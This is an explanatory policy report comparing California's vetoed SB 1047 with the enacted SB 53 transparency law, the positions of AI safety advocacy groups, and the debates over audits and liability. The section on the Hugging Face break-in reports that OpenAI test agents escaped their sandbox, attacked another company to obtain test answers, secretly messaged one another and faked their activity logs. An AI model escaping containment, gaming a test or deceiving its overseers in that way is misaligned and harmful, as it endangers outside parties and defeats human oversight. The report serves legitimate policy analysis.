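# How AI safety advocacy groups judge transparency laws against licensing and liability

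## What SB 1047 would have required and what SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, must disclose information about them and report serious safety incidents to the state. They may not punish safety staff who warn of catastrophic danger. The largest developers must also publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill also written by Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to hire outside auditors. Some AI safety groups campaigned for both bills, but people in the wider movement disagree about how far a disclosure law goes towards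 the rules they want.

### The groups and their part in the two bills

Encode, founded as Encode Justice, is a youth-led organisation that lobbies on AI. Economic Security California Action campaigns in California on incomes and corporate power. The Secure AI Project works on legislation against the most severe AI risks. The Center for AI Safety is a research non-profit in San Francisco, and its Action Fund lobbies. The center is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which several hundred experts and executives signed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, organised the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, spent two decades on the technical problem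 of controlling an AI more intelligent than people and now argues for an international halt.

In California, a bill's co-sponsors are usually outside organisations that formally back it and often help to draft it, whereas in the US Congress they are legislators who sign on to a colleague's bill. The California legislator who carries a bill is called its author. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, lists the co-sponsors of SB 1047 as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund and the other two remained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the hearing of 11 September, lists the Future of Life Institute among the registered supporters, but not MIRI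 or the Center for AI Safety. Absence from such a list is weak evidence of a group's position, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update theirs.

### Five kinds of rule

What these groups ask of governments falls under five headings:

- Disclosure with whistleblower protection. Developers publish safety plans and test results, report incidents, and may not punish staff who report dangers. A law that does this without saying how safe a model must be is a transparency-only law.
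- Duty of care with liability. A developer must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others and is legally responsible for harm that follows if it does not. A fine for a missing document is not liability in this sense. California's Civil Code already has a general rule of ordinary care, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* cites as existing law.
- Independent audit. An outside body checks whether a developer keeps its safety commitments or meets a standard.
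- Developer licensing. A company may not train or release a model until a public authority permits it. Evaluator licensing is a much smaller step: only approved bodies may audit or test models, and the developer itself needs no licence.
- International agreement. In its strongest form this is a halt agreement, a treaty under which states stop AI development beyond a set limit and verify that others do the same.

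SB 1047 would have required disclosure and audits and imposed a duty of care on developers, while SB 53 requires only disclosure. Neither bill required developers to obtain a licence.

### SB 1047 as the Legislature passed it

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. A model made by further training a covered model also counted if that training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill addressed four kinds of "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if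 a person did them; and other harms of comparable severity.

Before training a model, SB 1047 would have required a developer to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer was following it, and its measures had to satisfy a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full one on request. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.

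SB 1047 would also have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later summarised this as a bar on any model that posed an unreasonable risk "or could enable critical harm". That is broader than the bill, which did not prohibit a release merely because misuse was possible. Developers would not have needed approval to release a model. They would have had up to 30 days after the model first went into use to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance, so the state would have learned of the developer's judgment after the release.

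From 1 January 2026, yearly audits would have checked developers' compliance with all of these duties, including reasonable care, and developers would have had to publish redacted audit reports. An earlier draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, proposed audits from 2028. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

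Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have been mainly responsible for enforcement and could have sought court orders, damages and punitive damages. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model trained from scratch that the bill covered, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with rival developers' protocols.

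The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including seats for the open-source community, industry, and experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. A state agency would have written the audit rules, the guidance on preventing unreasonable risks and the updated computing thresholds, subject to the board's approval. The board would have had no power to approve or refuse a model.

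### The veto and the working group

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so applied stringent standards to even basic functions. He thought regulation needed a stronger basis in empirical evidence.

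Newsom also conceded that California should not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. He did not specifically criticize audits or reasonable care, so the veto is poor evidence that he rejected either in principle. Senator Scott Wiener replied, in a statement from his office, that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the input would have been welcome while there was still time to change the text. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety.

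Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's findings in June 2025. It took no position on any bill and offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". It recommended public disclosure of safety practices and testing, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test models.

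The working group strongly supported outside verification. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for an earlier hearing on 16 July, quotes the working group's argument at length. The working group argued that disclosure by developers can reveal only what developers know, and that developers on their own do not understand the risks of a technology this new. Third-party assessment adds far more people, a wider range of backgrounds, and independence from the company's commercial interests. The working group also reported that some people who commented on its draft worried that the field of AI evaluation was immature and had no settled standards. The committee took the working group's argument as grounds for compulsory audits, which went further than the group's general endorsement of third-party assessment.

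Liability gets hardly any attention in the working group's report compared with transparency. None of the eight principles deals with it, and it has no chapter. The discussion of third-party assessment mentions it as a cost that companies might reduce, because a developer that can prove good practice may be less exposed to lawsuits. Supporters and opponents of a duty of care can both cite the report on transparency, but it contains little to support either side on the duty itself.

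### What SB 53 requires

In April 2025, SB 53 only protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener added the disclosure duties after the working group finished. The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

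The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

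SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and review it every year. The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, responds when a model crosses them, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased models and handles risks from using them internally. Each company decides what its framework says, but a large developer that breaks its own published framework breaks the law. The company can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so how strict the obligation is depends heavily on what each company chooses to promise.

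Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed model, giving basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of any third-party involvement. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

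SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may take evidence of a specific and substantial danger, or of a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who makes a report through it.

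Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones have reporting duties but face no matching fine. The Legislature wrote in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". That finding creates no duty, although the law leaves existing rights and remedies untouched.

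| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue |
| Safety plan | Must satisfy reasonable care | Company chooses the content and must follow it |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against critical harm | None |
| Limit on release | No release at unreasonable risk | None |
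| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers on critical risks | Employees who manage critical risks |
| State body | Board of Frontier Models approves rules and guidance | Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
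| Top civil penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

### What the September 2025 amendments took out

SB 53 was stronger in July, when the Assembly committee secured a requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow. The audits would have been narrower than those in SB 1047, with auditors checking whether a developer followed its own protocol and whether that protocol was clear enough to check. Amendments on 5 September removed the audit requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the amendments as a whole as a response to opponents' concerns, and noted that the audit requirement had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

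Contractors lost their whistleblower protection in the same round. The committee pointed out that this leaves out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, the specialists companies hire to find a model's weaknesses by attacking it.

Other changes reduced what the state and the public would learn. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. Developers originally had to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but now must report it only if it results in death or injury. They submit confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use instead of publishing the assessments on their websites. The Attorney General lost the power to update by regulation which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the Legislature. The amendments also excused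 false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and barred cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected to the revenue test. They cited the working group's warning that small firms can build risky models, with the Chinese company DeepSeek as the example. Their objection has some merit, because Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was the same, and SB 53 still applies based on computing power, and now also on company size.

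The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for the worst violations but rose for unknowing ones. In the draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in July, the $10 million maximum applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A first violation of that kind carried at most $1 million. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody carried at most $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to correct it without penalty. The final text sets a single maximum for all violations and has no such grace period. The same business groups objected to a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They did not get the 60 days, but the law ties the fine to the severity of the violation.

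## Why the groups support disclosure rules and what they say is missing

Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project kept sponsoring SB 53 after the September amendments removed the audits. In their public statements from 2025, they argued fairly fully for disclosure but said little about what the law left out. Most of the detailed criticism came from other organisations. The escape of AI agents at OpenAI in July 2026 was the law's first serious test.

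### What each group said of SB 53

Encode, which now calls itself Encode AI, welcomed the disclosure duties on 9 July 2025, the day Wiener announced them and a week before the Assembly committee secured the audits. In the press release, Encode AI (2025), its founder and president, Sneha Revanur, said the bill reflected a common-sense consensus. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel and formerly of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said Californians did not have to choose between innovation and safety. Adam Billen testified for Encode at the 11 September hearing (CalMatters, *Adam Billen*), after the audits had been removed. Encode remained as positive as before, and on 29 September Revanur called the group "incredibly proud" of its work on the law, without asking for more (KQED, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*).

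In Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), the group's director, Teri Olle, covers the transparency rules in half a sentence. Most of her statement on the signing is about CalCompute, the public computing cluster, which she said would open AI infrastructure to people outside a handful of companies. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said in July that the bill would let the public see how developers keep their systems secure.

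Michael Kleinman, head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, was a little less satisfied. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025), a statement of 3 October, he applauded Newsom and added that "more work remains", though the only further step he named was strong federal standards. He also likened the law's protections to the safeguards on medicines, aircraft and sandwich shops. That comparison overstates what SB 53 does, because a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it sells a new medicine, and no one has to approve a frontier model.

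The Center for AI Safety described the bill less enthusiastically. Its September 2025 newsletter issue, *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, because the earlier bill had required specific controls such as a shutdown capability. The newsletter presented this weakness mainly as a reason Newsom was more likely to sign, and did not call for stronger rules. It represents the views of the research center, so it is poor evidence of what the separate Action Fund thought. The Future of Life Institute signed the co-sponsors' main letter of support in August 2025. The center, the Action Fund and MIRI did not, but this does not show that they opposed the bill.

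The co-sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, probably settled for what Newsom would sign, though this is an inference. They had backed audits and a duty of care only a year earlier, and their silence doesn't show that they were content, because groups seldom list a law's defects just after helping to pass it. Calvin's remarks in 2026, after the OpenAI incident, fit this explanation.

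### The argument for disclosure

The co-sponsors set out their reasoning most fully in the August letter, which Encode AI published and more than thirty organisations signed. They began by pointing out that the largest developers warn that their own systems could pose serious risks and have promised to manage them, but that before SB 53 no law required them to tell the public how they did so or to report it when something went wrong.

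First, disclosure rules turn those promises into duties. A company that must publish its safety plan and follow it can no longer quietly drop a commitment when a rival gets ahead. Encode named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had already made such commitments, and said the bill would level the playing field between them. There is good evidence that companies back away from voluntary promises. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The finding is weaker support for SB 53 as a remedy, because the law still lets a company withdraw a promise as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

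Disclosure also produces evidence for later rules. Woodside called it "evidence-generating policy" in an interview in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), explaining that nobody yet knows what all the harms will be. If lawmakers write detailed standards now, they may lock in the wrong ones, but if they wait, a serious harm may come first. Published risk assessments and incident reports would let them write better rules sooner. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 on the same ground in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law. They call it a critical first step that should not be the last, and they want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's working group, so the report partly reflects his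 view of an approach he helped design.

The case for protecting insiders is that the companies supply all of this information, so somebody has to be able to say when it is false. The letter quoted the working group's observation that conduct can be clearly dangerous, and against company policy, without breaking any existing law. California's ordinary whistleblower rules cover reports of legal violations, so they may not protect an employee who reports such conduct. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the state would have to rely on whistleblowers to find out whether companies were complying.

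The three parts depend on one another because, without incident reports or protected insiders, the public has only the company's word that it follows its published plan. The co-sponsors also stressed that the bill would cost little. They told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it prescribed no technical standards and demanded little compared with what large companies already did. This was a sensible argument to make to a committee concerned with costs, but critics cite the same points as weaknesses of the bill.

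### Four gaps in a disclosure law

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published the most systematic version of that complaint in November 2025 under the title *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The group argued against copying SB 53 into federal law. It called the state law a good first step but said the law lacks verification, minimum standards, easy updating and emergency powers.

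**Verification.** SB 53 requires companies to follow their own plans but sets up no routine check that they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected enforcement to rely on press reports, insider tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and therefore to catch only egregious cases. The text of the law supports this expectation. A company may also redact trade secrets from what it publishes. It must keep the full version for five years, but SB 53 gives officials no specific right to inspect it, though SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request the unredacted plan. Seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that handled the bill, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

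Two assessments from Stanford Law School show how much of the bill's accountability rested on audits. *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (August 2025) gave the bill a 5 for accountability and listed the audit mandate first among its reasons. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rated the enacted law 1, or "vague", and named the missing audits as the first gap. The two used different scales, so the size of the drop means little, but it clearly reflects the loss of the audit mandate. Across ten principles, the later analysis found partial alignment on three (security, transparency and cooperation), vague alignment on five and none on two. It noted that SB 1047 would have done better on safety, accountability and governance. Some of the low marks are for things SB 53 was not meant to do, such as tracing the origin of training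 data, and are weak evidence of how well it handles catastrophic risk.

**Minimum standards.** Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that nothing in SB 53 stops a large company from publishing a plan that says, in effect, "we do essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The company must describe its approach to matters such as thresholds, mitigations and outside assessors, but it could write that it uses none of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk, which suggests that "we do not" is an acceptable answer. The company would then comply with its plan by doing nothing. It must also summarise the risk assessments made under its plan, both when it releases a model and in its reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but it would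 have no assessments to summarise.

The company must still report a critical safety incident, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If its engineers had evidence of serious danger, it could be penalized up to $1 million for claiming that the risks were unimportant. But SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to manage such risks, and a company that does nothing about them might have no such employees. The same plan would have failed immediately under SB 1047, which required a plan's measures to amount to reasonable care.

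No large developer is likely to publish such a document. It would alarm customers and invite new legislation, and the leading companies already had safety plans before the law. A court might also refuse to accept a document that describes no measures as a description of an approach. More realistically, a company could weaken its plan year by year, each time lawfully. Americans for Responsible Innovation also pointed out that under SB 53, a developer that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty to reduce it unless its own plan says it will.

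The difficulty of updating SB 53 is the weakest of the four objections to it as a state law, as Americans for Responsible Innovation largely conceded. California's legislators pass hundreds of bills a year and can amend it, while Congress might leave a federal version untouched for years. Newsom's office has also said that the law's design allows for updates. But the only updating procedure in SB 53 is narrow. Each year, starting by January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. This requirement does not cover the definition that failed in 2026, that of a critical safety incident.

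Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a federal law to give government experts the legal authority to plan for an imminent catastrophe and respond to it. SB 53 requires a developer to warn the authorities within 24 hours if life is in danger, but it gives no official the power to make the company switch anything off. SB 1047 would have gone part of the way by letting the Attorney General ask a court for an order. The lack of emergency powers is less urgent than the lack of verification, because such powers are of little use to a government that does not know there is an emergency.

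### The dispute over whistleblowers

A state without auditors depends heavily on insiders, and the September amendments reduced how many of them SB 53 protects. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that early drafts covered contractors, board members, corporate officers and all employees, not only those in safety roles. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had signed the August letter, called the narrowing concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, said that if this were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be nowhere near good enough.

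Winshell and Rosenberg also argued that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. Rosenberg said an employee would need a crystal ball to prove in advance how much damage a flaw would do. This criticism goes too far, because the law doesn't require proof. It protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The real difficulty is the size of the danger, since a risk to ten people does not count. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also pointed out that California law already protects every employee who reports a violation of law, which now includes violations of SB 53. That leaves contractors unprotected, along with employees outside safety roles who see a danger that breaks no law.

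Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, defended the narrower text. He said that if too many people had these protections, more people might use them unfairly against the companies, and that the sponsors took seriously the developers' wish to protect trade secrets and stay out of public disputes. This defence is only partly convincing, because SB 53 protects only reports made to public authorities or inside the company, and it exempts reports to the Attorney General from public records requests. A contractor who used those channels would not be publishing trade secrets. Wiener told the newspaper that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to say who had asked for them.

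### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. According to KQED, OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents got online through a flaw in an internal software service. They then attacked Hugging Face, apparently because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own test.

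Under SB 53, OpenAI did not have to tell the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recounted. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
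- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, so the first three categories don't apply. The fourth is a closer call than Snow's answer suggests. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to bring out hacking, which is different from deceiving OpenAI. Later in August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Given those facts, the state could at least have argued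 that the fourth category applied, if it could also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The office has since said that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute had warned about this feature of the law in September 2025, when she told the San Francisco Public Press that the theft of model weights should be a huge red flag for the authorities even if nobody has yet been injured. The same reasoning applies to a model that escapes. If reporting is meant to give lawmakers evidence before a disaster, a rule that mostly applies only after injuries provides that evidence too late. Anthropic and Meta disclosed unauthorised access by their own systems soon afterwards, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 had not covered those incidents either. The public knows of them mainly because companies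 chose to disclose them, so the number of other incidents is unknown.

The investigation also exposed the lack of verification. OpenAI voluntarily gave METR and Redwood access and set the terms. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. Calvin said they had done a good job but had barely addressed OpenAI's organisational failures.

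Wiener's view changed over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that the work was not finished. By September he was saying that SB 1047 would have covered the incident and that critics who had called its risks science fiction were wrong. He had an interest in saying so, since he wrote both bills and was running for Congress, but he is probably right about the reporting clause. SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had yet been injured. Examples included a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls. If the models met the bill's size and cost thresholds, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report. Its best defence would have been that a break-in at a software company did not increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million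 of damage.

A report would not have stopped the agents. Calvin made a broader claim for SB 1047, that it would have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against a loss of control. It is impossible to know whether those measures would have caught this flaw. The reporting rule's failure supports a better disclosure law, and legislators could fix the rule by rewriting one definition. The restrictions on the investigation are better evidence for mandatory audits than the rule's failure is.

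Other laws may still apply to the incident. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under the state's computer-access law, asking for an injunction but no damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

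OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely matches the Hugging Face break-in. It would probably not cover a different escape that OpenAI disclosed the same week, in which a model got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

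## Duty of care, liability and mandatory audits

SB 53 can penalize a developer for hiding a danger but not for failing to fix it. California lawmakers gave up both a duty of care and independent audits before passing SB 53, and New York gave up its own version of the duty. The debate over audits has since moved largely to Congress.

### What a negligence claim has to prove

People who suffer from someone else's carelessness usually sue for negligence. Suppose a company's own tests show that a new model gives real help in making a pathogen, the company releases it with weak filters, and a user starts an outbreak. A victim would have to prove four things:

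- Duty. The company owed reasonable care to the people its conduct could foreseeably hurt.
- Breach. It did less than a reasonable developer would have done. Courts weigh how likely and how grave the harm was against the cost of preventing it, so skipping a cheap and effective filter would look bad.
- Causation. The outbreak would not have happened without the company's carelessness, and it was a foreseeable result. The company would reply that the attacker could have used a textbook or a rival's model, and that the attacker's crime was the real cause.
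- Harm. The victim suffered an injury or loss that the law compensates. A model that escapes and hurts nobody normally gives nobody a claim.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so victims don't have to prove a breach. California courts apply it to blasting and to defective products, but whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled. A civil penalty is money the state collects when a company breaks a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed, and victims get none of it. A liability shield removes or weakens a claim that victims would otherwise have, usually in return for the company doing something, such as getting certified.

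Both negligence and strict liability deter less well as the possible harm grows. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it stands to lose no more from a disaster costing ten times its value than from one costing exactly its value. This is a good reason to want checks before release as well as lawsuits afterwards.

### Did SB 1047 create a new duty?

Nathan Calvin argued in 2024 that SB 1047 largely restated a duty of reasonable care that companies already had. His argument is persuasive about the duty itself, because California's general rule of ordinary care makes no exception for AI developers. But the bill would have changed who could enforce the duty, and when. Victims can sue for damages only after an injury, whereas the bill would have let the Attorney General go to court over an imminent threat. Auditors would also have checked every year whether the developer was taking reasonable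 care, which nobody does under the ordinary rule.

The companies did not treat the bill as a restatement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalled in a December 2026 post on X that all the large AI companies detested SB 1047, far more than they disliked ordinary legislation (carried in full in Chinese translation by 凤凰网科技, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*, 2026). They may have objected to the audits and fines rather than the duty, so this does not refute Calvin.

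Opponents made three main objections to the duty. One was that "reasonable care" is too vague to follow when nobody has agreed on how to make a frontier model safe. But negligence law has always used general standards like this, and doctors and engineers already work under them. The standard also rises as knowledge improves, without a new law. Still, the vagueness matters more for AI than for medicine, because frontier developers have only a few rivals to look to, rather than the decades of professional practice that guide surgeons.

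A second objection concerned small companies and open developers, who publish their models' weights so that anyone can run or modify them. The reply on small companies is strong, because the bill's cost thresholds exempted all but very expensive models. The reply on open models is weaker, because a developer cannot recall published weights and can foresee that some users will remove the safeguards. A court might well have decided that reasonable care sometimes means not publishing, which is what open developers feared.

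A third objection was Newsom's complaint that regulation needed a firmer empirical basis. It is stronger against detailed technical rules than against a duty of care, which requires a company to respond to whatever evidence exists, including its own test results, and so requires little when there is no sign of danger.

Amodei objects to the safety advocates' tactics. He concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large company became neutral. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill and much of the letter in which Anthropic proposed amendments, and he tried to soften the industry's opposition. The other companies still found the amended bill too strict. Anthropic then sent a cautiously supportive letter, and Amodei called the governor. He now thinks that safety advocates unintentionally strengthened the coalition against regulation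 in 2025 and 2026 by pushing too strong a bill and turning it into a fight between camps. He is hardly a neutral judge of this, since his own company's compromise was the alternative.

The Future of Life Institute drew nearly the opposite lesson from the veto. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said in 2024 that the fierce lobbying showed that companies wanted to be accountable to no one, and he called for state, federal and global legislation. In 2026 the institute argued for AI liability rules in Europe, where the European Commission had by then abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive. The directive addressed the hardest steps of a claim. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused what the system did unless the company proved otherwise.

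### Whether SB 53 contains a duty of care

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what a company must write about and report. As Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out, the company need not reduce a risk it finds unless its own plan says so. The standard is therefore not a duty of care in the ordinary legal sense, although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that it turns abstract debates about safety into "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate".

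Brookings also describes the law as "governance by transparency" that avoids direct constraints on models, which is more accurate and hard to reconcile with a duty of care. The duty-of-care claim is true at most in the sense that a company must provide any safeguard it promises. But the company owes that duty to the state and sets the terms itself, whereas it would owe a duty of care to the people who might get hurt, on terms set by a court.

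SB 53 could still make a negligence suit easier to win. A developer whose published framework discusses biological weapons would find it very hard to say later that it could not have foreseen the use of its AI to make them. If the developer broke its own framework, a jury could treat that as evidence of carelessness, although internal rules do not settle what reasonable care is. Rival developers' frameworks would show what precautions were practical. Because the developer must keep the unredacted copy, a claimant's lawyers would know it existed and could ask a court to order its disclosure.

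California's Evidence Code might also help victims. Under it, courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law and the violation caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. A victim could argue that this rule covers a developer that broke its framework, because it also broke SB 53. The company would answer that SB 53 is a disclosure law that only the Attorney General enforces.

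None of this does much to help plaintiffs prove causation. The plans can also help the defence, since a company that followed a plan much like its rivals' could cite it as proof of reasonable care. Lawyers who foresee such suits may also advise companies to promise less, which would weaken the only part of SB 53 that requires them to do anything about risk.

### How New York gave up its rule on unreasonable risk

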